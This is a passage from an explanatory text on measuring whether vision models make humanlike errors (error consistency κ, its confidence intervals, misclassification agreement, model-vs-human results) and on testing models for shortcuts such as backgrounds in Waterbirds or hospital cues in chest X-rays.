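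A model can in principle exceed the human "ceiling", so the term is slightly misleading. The two people with identical strategies and lapses on a tenth of the trials have a κ of 0.64 with each other. A network with the same strategy but no lapses would have a κ of 0.78 with either of them, because only one person's lapses would reduce the agreement. A network that only reaches the human ceiling may therefore still have a somewhat different strategy.

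Agreement between people also reflects both random inconsistency and real differences in how they see. To separate the two, an experimenter can show each person the same stimuli twice and record how often the person is right and how often they give the same answer both times. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* describes this two-pass method, which comes from psychophysics. If two people each answer consistently but often disagree with each other, they probably differ in strategy.

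Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, used the method to work out how well the best possible model could predict a person. Observers saw two brief, noisy displays and chose the one that contained a certain striped pattern. If a person repeats their answer on a share x of the trials, the best possible model agrees with them on a share between:

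x and [1 + √(2x − 1)] ÷ 2

A person who repeats 82% of their answers could therefore agree with the best model on 82% to 90% of trials. The lower figure applies if the person is certain on some trials and guesses at random on the others. The higher figure applies if they are equally unsure on every trial. In that case, they give their preferred answer 90% of the time, and their answers on two passes match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82.

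Some models come close to this limit in simpler tasks. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* compared models with five people who saw the same 1,000 stimuli twice. For two of the three types of model, agreement with a person typically differed from that person's agreement with themselves by about two percentage points or less.

These figures are shares of matching answers, so they aren't on the same scale as κ. Object-recognition studies that use κ generally rely on agreement between people instead, which doesn't require showing anyone the same picture twice.

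### How many images are enough

κ comes from a limited number of images, and with a different sample it would have come out differently. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing data. For the silhouette example, the steps would be:

1. Draw 200 images at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
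2. Keep the person's and the network's results for each image together, and calculate κ for the new sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the values. The rest form a 95% confidence interval.

The interval for the example runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.29. The network is probably somewhat consistent with the person, but the consistency could be anywhere from negligible to fairly substantial. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.11 to 0.22. These intervals account for the choice of images but not for how much κ might change with a different person, which matters when a study has only four to six people per experiment.

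Published scores often average κ over several people, kinds of distortion, and strengths of each distortion. For these scores, Klein and colleagues repeat the whole calculation, including the averaging, on each new sample. They applied this method to well-known published comparisons and found that many differences between models were too small for the data to resolve.

They also test whether a κ could have arisen by chance. They simulate many pairs of observers with about the same accuracies as the real pair but with unrelated errors, and count how often the simulated κ is at least as far from 0 as the real one. For the silhouette example, this would happen about 1% of the time, so its κ is unlikely to be pure chance, though its size is very uncertain.

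Researchers can use the copying model to plan an experiment, because it can simulate results with any chosen accuracies and κ. They generate a series of right and wrong answers for one observer, copy the required share to the other and fill in the rest at random. Repeating the simulation shows how much the measured κ varies. When the true κ is 0.5, even 400 trials give a 95% interval about 0.2 wide, which is roughly as large as the difference between people and networks that some of these studies were designed to measure. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

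Accuracies near 0% or 100% widen the confidence interval for κ, which is nearly twice as wide at 95% correct as at 75%. Such accuracies also make the bootstrap values of κ too low on average, because in some samples one observer is always right or always wrong, and κ is then 0.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and not above 90%. This doesn't fit well with their advice to keep people at 50% accuracy, where κ is easiest to interpret, but they recommend the higher figure because people lose motivation when a task is too hard. At 75%, a tester can still use the correction factor to work out the copied share.

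Many existing data sets have fewer than 1,000 trials. In the original texture study, each person saw only 160 silhouettes and 160 line drawings, so κ for a single pair of observers is very imprecise on either set, although averaging over ten people helps.

### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. Suppose a person and two networks misclassify the same pictures of bears. The person and the first network call them dogs, while the second network calls them keyboards. Both networks have the same κ with the person, though most people would say the first network's mistakes are more humanlike.

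*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) uses the analogy of marking a multiple-choice exam. If two students keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding. A list of the questions each student got wrong wouldn't reveal this. A misleading question could also lead both students to the same wrong option, just as a misleading picture could lead two systems to the same wrong answer.

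Their measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers got wrong. It applies Cohen's kappa to the labels they gave:

misclassification agreement = (same wrong label − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

"Same wrong label" is the share of these images on which the two observers gave the same answer. Chance is the share expected from how often each observer used each label:

chance = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_C b_C

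Here aᵢ is the share of the first observer's answers to these images that were category i, bᵢ is the same share for the second observer, and C is the number of categories. The correction is needed because two observers who both click "dog" whenever they're unsure will often match by chance.

In the silhouette example, both observers were wrong on 31 images. Suppose that they gave the same wrong answer on 10 of these, a share of 0.32, and that chance agreement was 0.10. Their misclassification agreement would be (0.32 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or about 0.25.

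This measure uses labels, which κ ignores, but it leaves out the 80 images on which only one observer was right. Two observers could therefore score highly on it while usually failing on different images. It also depends on few images when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each right on 95% of 200 images can share at most ten errors, and would share an average of 0.5 if their errors were unrelated.

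Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found that κ and misclassification agreement often diverged. Pairs of observers with high κ but low misclassification agreement occurred mostly with badly degraded pictures, on which both observers had low accuracy. Pairs with low κ but high misclassification agreement occurred mostly with pictures on which accuracy was high. Xu and colleagues recommend using both measures and being careful with either one alone.

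They also propose class-level error similarity, which doesn't require the two observers to have seen the same images. For each true category, it compares how each observer's wrong answers were spread over the other categories. For example, it might compare how often each of them mistook bears for dogs, cats or chairs. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical. The score adds up the divergences D for all the categories, weighted by the number of errors w in each:

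class-level error similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_C D_C)

A score of 1 means that the two observers confuse categories in the same proportions. Researchers need only a table of how often each category was mistaken for each other one, so they can calculate the score for old studies that didn't publish the answers to individual images. But because the weights are counts of errors, the score tends to fall as the number of errors grows, even if the pattern of confusion stays the same, so it is safest for comparing pairs of observers who made similar numbers of errors. It is also a molar measure in Green's terms, because it doesn't show whether two observers who confuse bears with dogs equally often do so on the same pictures.

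*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces CAPA, a related measure for language models that also accounts for the probability each model assigns to the possible answers.

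## Do models make the mistakes people make?

In 2020, *Beyond accuracy* calculated κ for 16 standard CNNs and the ten people who had seen the conflict images, silhouettes and line drawings in the texture study. It also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network that its designers considered the best current model of the brain regions primates use to recognise objects. A recurrent network feeds some of its results back into earlier steps instead of processing a picture in a single pass. The values below are for the conflict images.

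| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

All three networks agreed with people only slightly more than chance predicts, but CORnet-S and ResNet-50 agreed closely with each other. Since those two are about equally accurate, they agreed as often as they would if 71% of one network's results had been copied from the other.

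### How much of the gap comes from accuracy

A conflict image has no correct answer, so the study counted the shape as correct. By that standard, people were right about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 18%. Accuracies that far apart limit κ to about 0.12, so ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half the maximum possible. The limit for line drawings is even lower, about 0.05, because people named 87% of them correctly and ResNet-50 14%.

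*Beyond accuracy* concludes from the low κ values that people and CNNs very probably use different strategies. That is likely true, but the main evidence for it on conflict images is that people chose the shape and networks the texture. The shape-bias scores had already shown this, so the low κ adds little.

The same problem affects a result about training on repainted pictures. Among four ResNet-50s, κ with people rose from 0.066 to 0.195 as shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%. But choosing the shape counts as correct on these images, so a network that does so more often has accuracy closer to people's, which allows a higher κ.

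Silhouettes are a fairer test, because ResNet-50's accuracy on them allows a κ of up to about 0.56. On silhouettes, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet agreed more with people, and ImageNet accuracy accounted for about 25% of the variation in κ. Conflict images and line drawings showed no such trend, and AlexNet, from 2012, agreed with people as much as much newer networks did. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks agreed slightly less with people. That comparison depends on very few errors, because it had only two human observers and everyone was right about 96% of the time.

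### Why the agreement between CNNs was a surprise

In all three experiments, pairs of CNNs agreed with each other more than pairs of people did, even though any two people have much the same visual system. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Engineers often combine several networks in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out, but this works poorly if the networks all fail on the same pictures.

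People's lapses explain some of the difference, since they lower people's κ with each other and a network has none. But the absence of lapses alone can't produce a κ of 0.79, so the same pictures must also be difficult for both networks.

CORnet-S was the bigger disappointment, because it did very well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models partly by how well they predict neural activity in primates, but still made the mistakes of an ordinary CNN. This doesn't show that feedback is useless for making networks more like people, because CORnet-S is a single network and the experiment used short displays and a mask to limit feedback in the human observers.

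### Fifty-two models and seventeen kinds of picture

Geirhos and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2021, with 52 models, 90 people and 85,120 human trials. Five of their 17 image sets each contained one kind of altered image: sketches, repainted pictures, line drawings, silhouettes or conflict images. The other 12 used distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, most of them at several strengths. In the 2018 distortion study, different people had seen different pictures, so their mistakes could not be compared. The researchers therefore collected new answers for these 12 sets. They published the data and code as a benchmark called model-vs-human.

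The table gives averages over all 17 sets, excluding undistorted pictures and distortions so strong that people were right less than 20% of the time.

| Models | Training pictures | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 standard CNNs | 1 million | 40–62% | 0.15–0.21 |
| 8 CNNs trained without labels | 1 million | 47–68% | 0.14–0.18 |
| 5 ResNet-50s with adversarial training of different strengths | 1 million | 50–55% | 0.18–0.24 |
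| 5 vision transformers | 1 or 14 million | 58–73% | 0.21–0.22 |
| 6 BiT-M models (large CNNs) | 14 million | 65–69% | 0.20–0.25 |
| 2 SWSL models (CNNs) | 940 million | 68–70% | 0.21–0.24 |
| Noisy Student (a CNN) | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |
| CLIP (a vision transformer) | 400 million, with text | 71% | 0.28 |

In 2018, people did much better than networks on distorted pictures. The best models had since caught up with people in accuracy on most of the image sets, and Noisy Student was well ahead of people. But people's errors still matched other people's errors more closely than any model's errors did.

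A more accurate model can make errors that are less humanlike. Noisy Student was the most accurate model by far, but its κ was lower than the 0.208 of an ordinary ResNet-50, which was right only 56% of the time. Strengthening the adversarial training of a ResNet-50 raised its κ from 0.178 to 0.240 while its accuracy fell from 54.5% to 50.1%.

In a statistical analysis of all 52 models, those trained on large datasets had a higher κ on average, and transformers had a small advantage over CNNs. But more training data did not always raise an individual model's κ. The SWSL version of ResNet-50, trained on 940 million images, was much more accurate than the standard version (68% against 56%), but its κ was almost the same, at 0.211. The two larger vision transformers had a slightly lower κ when trained on 14 million images than when trained on one million.

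The average also hides a difference between image sets. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, conflict images and blurred pictures, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ with people. On the other 12 sets, more accurate models did not have higher κ with people. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL were the first models to agree more with people than with standard models.

The limits that accuracy places on κ probably explain much of this split. People were more accurate than most models on the first five sets, so a more accurate model came closer to human accuracy and could have a higher κ. On the other 12, many models were more accurate than people, so a more accurate model moved further from human accuracy. Klein and colleagues warn that a model can score as less humanlike simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

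### What is special about CLIP?

CLIP had the highest κ, and Geirhos and colleagues tested several explanations. The amount of data can't fully explain the result, because Noisy Student learned from nearly as many pictures and had one of the lower scores. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so the researchers also tested whether better labels made the difference. They had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results, but it was no more robust than the ordinary one and hardly more consistent with people. Training with text wasn't enough either, because the version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did badly on most of the altered pictures. The advantage seems to come from combining training with text and a transformer, though the researchers don't explain why.

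### Do networks share mistakes because they share shortcuts?

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that CNNs agree so closely because they learn from the same pictures. If ImageNet contains an easy shortcut, all networks flexible enough to find it will use it and then fail on the same pictures. If this is right, networks with different designs but the same training pictures should agree more than networks with the same design but different training pictures. ResNet-50 should also agree more with a flexible network than with one whose design prevents it from using the same cues.

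The table gives each network's κ with an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Network | Sketches | Repainted pictures | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

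Both predictions hold on all five sets, though the difference is small for silhouettes in the first comparison and for conflict images in the second. Differences in accuracy again weaken this evidence. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures recognises them far more accurately than an ordinary one, so the two couldn't have had a high κ on that set whatever cues they used. A high κ also wouldn't show that two networks share a shortcut, because both might just fail on pictures that are hard to make out.

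A developer who checks one model's answers against another's may be reassured when they agree, but if both models learned from the same pictures, they may be making the same mistake.

### Which differences are large enough to trust

The 2021 study reported κ without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues added them using 10,000 bootstrap samples. The gap between people and models remained, and CLIP still ranked first. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so we can't tell from the data whether, for example, one BiT-M model is more humanlike than the next.

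The ranking as a whole is more stable than this suggests. The researchers compared the original order with the order in each new sample using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average was 0.88. The paper takes this to mean that a pair has an 88% chance of keeping its order, but if there are no ties, the right figure is 94%:

share that keep their order = (1 + τ) ÷ 2 = (1 + 0.88) ÷ 2 = 0.94

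About 80 of the 1,326 possible pairs among the 52 models would swap order in a typical new sample, and most of these pairs presumably have similar scores. It is reasonable to conclude that CLIP makes more humanlike errors than AlexNet (κ of 0.28 against 0.17), but not that a model with a κ of 0.21 makes more humanlike errors than one with 0.20.

Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, which uses the 2021 human data for part of its ranking. A version of CLIP came first again, but any other model in the top ten could have been second. The intervals for this ranking are rougher because the researchers had to simulate the models' answers to individual pictures, which Brain-Score doesn't store.

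### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

Another possible explanation for the progress in accuracy is that models such as CLIP learn from web pictures, many of which are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. A picture that was out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet may be ordinary for CLIP. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions that are unlikely to occur even in LAION, a collection of billions of web pictures.

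The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs from 16 categories. Nineteen students classified the distorted photographs in 11,400 laboratory trials. Unlike the observers in earlier studies, the students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, which gave them plenty of time for a second look.

| Distortion | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Each tile of the picture replaced by another photograph of similar colour | 58% | 54% |
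| Strips shifted sideways and colours pulled apart | 79% | 78% |
| Picture redrawn in short vertical lines | 55% | 58% |
| Alternate squares made lighter and darker | 63% | 99% |
| Squares, circles and stars scattered on top | 40% | 81% |
| Small pieces of other photographs scattered on top | 36% | 53% |

The best model, a vision transformer called EVA, was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. An ordinary ResNet-50 was right 19.9% of the time. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. The best models' accuracy therefore doesn't come only from seeing similar distortions in training.

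Their mistakes were still different from people's. The appendix gives κ values from 0.15 to 0.45, while the main text gives a range of 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become better than people by using strategies that people don't use. But each person saw different pictures, so the study has only one human answer per picture and can't measure how far people agree with one another. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether a κ of 0.45 is low or close to the level of agreement between people. Li and colleagues also seem to have calculated κ over all five strengths together, which tends to raise it.

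The results with scattered pieces of photographs are better evidence of a different strategy. These pieces covered between 66% and 92% of the object on average, yet some models still named it more often than people could. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used the parts of the background that were still visible. If so, they got the right answers from a cue that most users wouldn't intend. When GPT-4o was wrong about the same pictures, it typically named something in one of the scattered pieces and missed the large object behind them.

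### Sorting distortions by how hard people find them

A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.2 have no common scale. In 2026, Xu and colleagues put the model-vs-human distortions on a single scale based on human accuracy. They first converted each accuracy a to a logit, which spreads out values close to 100%:

logit(a) = ln(a ÷ (1 − a))

The difficulty score of a distortion is then:

difficulty = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) ÷ standard deviation without it

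Without distortion, people's mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced accuracy to 70% (a logit of 0.85) would have a score of (0.85 − 2.14) ÷ 0.28, or about −4.6.

The researchers used a statistical procedure to sort the scores into four groups: barely distorted, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people were guessing. They compared 31 models with people on the two middle groups. For each model, they averaged κ with misclassification agreement and divided the result by the human ceiling.

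| Difficulty for people | Closest to people | Furthest from people |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | vision-language models and CNNs | vision transformers |
| Very hard | vision-language models and vision transformers | CNNs |

The paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and transformers, but its results and abstract match the table. No model came close to the agreement between people in either group.

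The change of order might mean that CNNs and people use similar cues when a picture is only slightly degraded. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that texture and shape usually point to the same answer in such pictures, so observers who rely on different cues can still succeed and fail on the same ones. Strong blur or noise destroys the fine texture that CNNs depend on, and their κ with people falls almost to zero.

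Differences in accuracy could more simply explain at least part of the change. Transformers tend to be more accurate than people on mildly distorted pictures, and CNNs often do much worse than people on severely distorted ones. In each group of distortions, the models with the lowest scores may be those whose accuracy is furthest from people's. Dividing the scores by the agreement between people doesn't correct for this difference in accuracy.

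The families also differ in more than design, because the vision-language models learned from far more images than most of the others. The study counts EfficientNet, a CNN, as one of its nine transformers. The advantage of vision-language models is the most reliable of these findings, because it appears at both levels of difficulty and is consistent with CLIP ranking first in the 2021 study.

### Errors of newer vision-language models

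The κ values so far come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Studies of newer models have mostly used other tasks, such as describing a scene or searching it for an object.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared ten years of models that describe pictures in words. It separates detection errors, in which a model leaves out an object that people considered relevant, from recognition errors, in which it detects the object but misidentifies it. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the older models' descriptions were about as good as the worst human ones. On a second collection, CSB, they were clearly worse than that and missed many more objects, so testing the older models only on MS-COCO would have hidden how much they missed. The newer models, which are built on large language models, detected most objects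 in both collections and described the CSB pictures about as well as people did, but they still made some recognition errors.

Visual search is a classic task for studying human attention. People find a red bar among green ones almost instantly, however many there are. When they look for a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones, each extra bar slows them down, because no single property sets the target apart. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, gave current models tasks of this kind. Models have no reaction time comparable to a person's, so she counted the words and word fragments they produced while reasoning.

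The models' effort followed the human pattern. When one property was enough to identify the target, effort stayed flat as the number of items grew. When the target was defined by a combination of two properties, effort rose with the number of items. The strongest models remained accurate on these harder searches, while weaker ones did no better than guessing. A control test showed that the models could make out the small shapes. Wick also found differences between the models and people, and similar effort doesn't imply a similar process. A model that checked items one by one in writing would also take longer with more items, even if its process had little in common with human attention.

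κ is also harder to measure for models that answer in words, because such a model can give different answers to the same picture on different tries. When it does, a κ based on one answer per picture is too low, as it is when people have lapses, so a fair comparison would need to show the model each picture several times.

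## Testing a model for a suspected shortcut

A low κ means that a model and people fail on different pictures, but it doesn't reveal which cue the model used. If someone already suspects a cue, such as the water behind a duck, there is a more direct test. It combines conflict images, cues shown alone, and people and models doing the same task:

1. Write down the intended cue and the rival cue before looking at any results. For a model that sorts waterbirds from landbirds, the intended cue is the bird and the rival is the background.
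2. Make or collect images in which the two cues vary independently. This takes all four combinations: each kind of bird on water and on land.
3. Show people and the model each cue alone, such as a bird on plain grey and a lake without a bird. If the model can't recognise the bird alone, its mistakes on conflict images may only mean that the bird is too small. If it can't tell a lake from a forest, the background can't be its shortcut.
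4. Run people and the model on all four combinations, with the same answer options.
5. Compare accuracy where the cues agree with accuracy where they conflict:

gap = accuracy where the cues agree − accuracy where they conflict

The test includes people because conflict images can be harder for everyone. For example, a brown duck may be hard to see among leaves. If people's accuracy drops by 3 percentage points and the model's drops by 40, the difficulty of the images explains little of the model's drop.

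Editing can also distort the result. A duck pasted onto a forest has unnatural edges and lighting, which might confuse even a model that ignores backgrounds. To correct for this, researchers can paste the birds in all four combinations of bird and background, so that the ducks on water are pasted too. Any harm that pasting does equally to both kinds of image then doesn't affect the gap between them.

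Sometimes the data lacks one combination of cue and class, so the tester has to create it. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) uses a collection of skin images in which coloured patches appear only in benign cases, and adds patches to 479 malignant test images. A model that relies on patches to identify benign cases would misclassify those images as benign.

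### Two models with the same score

Suppose the background matches the species in 95% of bird photographs. A model that uses only the background is right on every matching photograph and wrong on the rest, so it scores 95%. A model that uses only the bird and makes mistakes on 5% of images, whatever the background, also scores 95%. On conflict images, where the background doesn't match the species, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 95%.

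A few conflict images can distinguish the background-only model from the bird-only model. One correct answer rules out the background-only model. The chance that the bird-only model gets three conflict images in a row wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. A random sample of 100 photographs contains about five conflict images, so an ordinary test set often includes enough evidence. Testers miss it because they look only at the average.

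Real models usually mix cues. Suppose a model follows the background on a random share b of the images and uses the bird on the rest, with the same 95% accuracy:

accuracy where the cues agree = b + 0.95(1 − b)

accuracy where they conflict = 0.95(1 − b)

The gap between these is exactly b, the share of answers that the background decided. The ordinary score contains no information about b, because it is 95% for every mixture:

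0.95 × [b + 0.95(1 − b)] + 0.05 × 0.95(1 − b) = 0.95

A model might also use the background only when the bird is hard to see. For example, it might recognise the bird itself in 80% of photographs and rely on the background in the other 20%.

| Model | Cues agree | Cues conflict | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Bird only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Background on a random 40% of images, bird on the rest | 97% | 57% | 95% |
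| Bird when clear, background when not | 100% | 80% | 99% |

The last model has the best ordinary score even though it uses the background. Its gap is 20 points, the same as that of a random mixture with b = 0.2. A tester can tell the two apart by sorting the conflict images by how clearly they show the bird, because the last model makes mistakes only on the unclear ones.

Measuring how much a model relies on each of two cues takes more images than telling whether it relies entirely on one or the other. If a model's true score on conflict images is 57%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five conflict images and 5 points with 100. An ordinary test set would need about 2,000 photographs to include 100 conflict images, so it is usually easier to make them.

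### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a very similar test, called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

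The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had an average test accuracy of 97.3% when the groups were weighted by their share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A tester therefore needs new conflict images, because a network can memorise the few it trained on.

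Average accuracy barely changes when a model relies on the shortcut. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the images, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the 0% of a model that uses only the background.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how well the model knows each class. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* gives all four scores for a standard model:

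| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 95.3% | 40.8% |
| Waterbirds | 12.5% | 77.0% |

The worst score is 12.5%, but the model also did worse on waterbirds than on landbirds when the background matched, probably because more than three-quarters of the training images show landbirds. Its average score across the two kinds of bird is 86% when the cues agree and 27% when they conflict. This 59-point gap is a better estimate of the background's influence than the 12.5% score.

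By 2026, special training could largely remove the shortcut, but ordinary training still left much of it. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained models with and without the conflict images and reported their worst-group accuracies.

| Model and training | With conflict images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
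| Vision transformer, ordinary training | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50, last layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-50, backgrounds swapped during training | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Retraining the last layer works well only if the training set includes birds on the "wrong" background. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which makes such images. They train a small network to separate bird from background, using 287 images that one person labelled in a little over four hours. A program then fills the holes where the birds were and pastes other birds onto the backgrounds.

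Scores for the same method can differ a lot between studies. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed to reduce errors in the worst group, reached 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison and 91.6% in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026). The second study used the background labels both to train the model and to choose its final version. Roder and Schweighofer chose the final version by ordinary accuracy, which may explain their lower figure.

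Large general-purpose models can use the shortcut without any training on Waterbirds. A version of CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% in Roder and Schweighofer's test, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 47.2% for another version. Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, scored 70.6% when the prompt told it to ignore the background and did much worse without that instruction. Roder and Schweighofer tested no closed models, so these results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

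*SpurLens* (2025) warns that Waterbirds is a poor test for language-capable models, since the odd look of its pasted pictures may itself cause mistakes. All the models tested there still showed a substantial gap. How much a model relies on the background also depends on the task. The version of CLIP that scored 31.5% on Waterbirds had worst-group accuracies between 80% and 92% on Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated dogs on six backgrounds.

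### The network that recognised the hospital

A tester often can't swap the rival cue in real medical images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) separated the cues in other ways in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The intended cue was the state of the lungs, and the rival cue was anything that revealed the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

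They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined X-rays from both hospitals.

A CNN trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. When all the patients come from one hospital, the network can't use the hospital's identity to rank them. On the Indiana X-rays, it scored 0.815.

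A second network, trained to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but it could also identify the hospital from most other regions, so cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital.

That result shows only that the cue was available. To test whether a pneumonia network would use it, Zech and colleagues made five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

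| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. This is strong evidence that it used the hospital as a cue, because nothing else differed systematically between the training sets. The harm to its performance in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. Each AUC in the last column could therefore be off by about 0.1 in either direction.

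*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports the same problem in models for detecting COVID-19, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Models trained on a collection from a single region also did well on familiar sources and badly on new ones, although the researchers had expected such a collection to contain fewer shortcuts.

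Patients, machines and labelling can all change at once at a new hospital, so a fall in accuracy there doesn't identify the cue a model relies on. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes a more specific test. The researchers took patients whose records showed whether they had another kind of pneumonia, and changed which of them counted as positive. In one version, other kinds of pneumonia counted as positive along with COVID-19. If a supposed COVID-19 detector did better under that definition, it would probably be detecting pneumonia in general.

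### Taking the picture away

A model that answers questions about pictures may rely on the wording of the question instead of the picture. The simplest test is to replace the picture with a blank image. This is the most extreme form of suppression because it removes every visual cue, whereas smoothing weakens only one. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the wording.

*CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) ran a blank-image test on 15 open vision-language models, using 1,500 test diagrams from Wikipedia. Each diagram has four multiple-choice questions, and the test used the simplest, which asks about something visible in the diagram. When shown the diagram, the models were right 80.6% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

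Chi and colleagues report that the effect of the wording averaged about 15%, but they don't state the baseline. If they mean 15 percentage points above guessing, the models got about 40% right with no diagram. They also report that some models did about as well without the diagram as with it, and that larger models tended to depend less on the wording. Before these tests, the researchers had used Google's Gemini to write the questions and had discarded any diagram whose simplest question Gemini could answer reliably without seeing the diagram.

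One example question was which colour represented the television channel ITV4 in a graph. A version of LLaMA with 90 billion parameters correctly answered teal without being given the graph, and its output included the reasoning that the channel probably had a distinctive colour. One correct answer could easily be luck, so the evidence has to come from the average over many questions.

A model that scores well with blank images may still read the diagram when it has one and guess from the wording only when it doesn't. The test finds questions that a model can answer without the image, so it is more useful for checking a benchmark than for showing that a model relies on a shortcut.

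A tester can also train a simple classifier on the text alone. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, did this for a benchmark in which models judge whether a caption is sarcastic about its picture. Their classifier was right 99.6% of the time. The sarcastic captions came from social media and a language model had written the literal ones, so differences in writing style could reveal which were sarcastic. Vision-language models that haven't trained on these captions may not have learned this pattern, but any model that trains on them could.

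### Two pictures, one question

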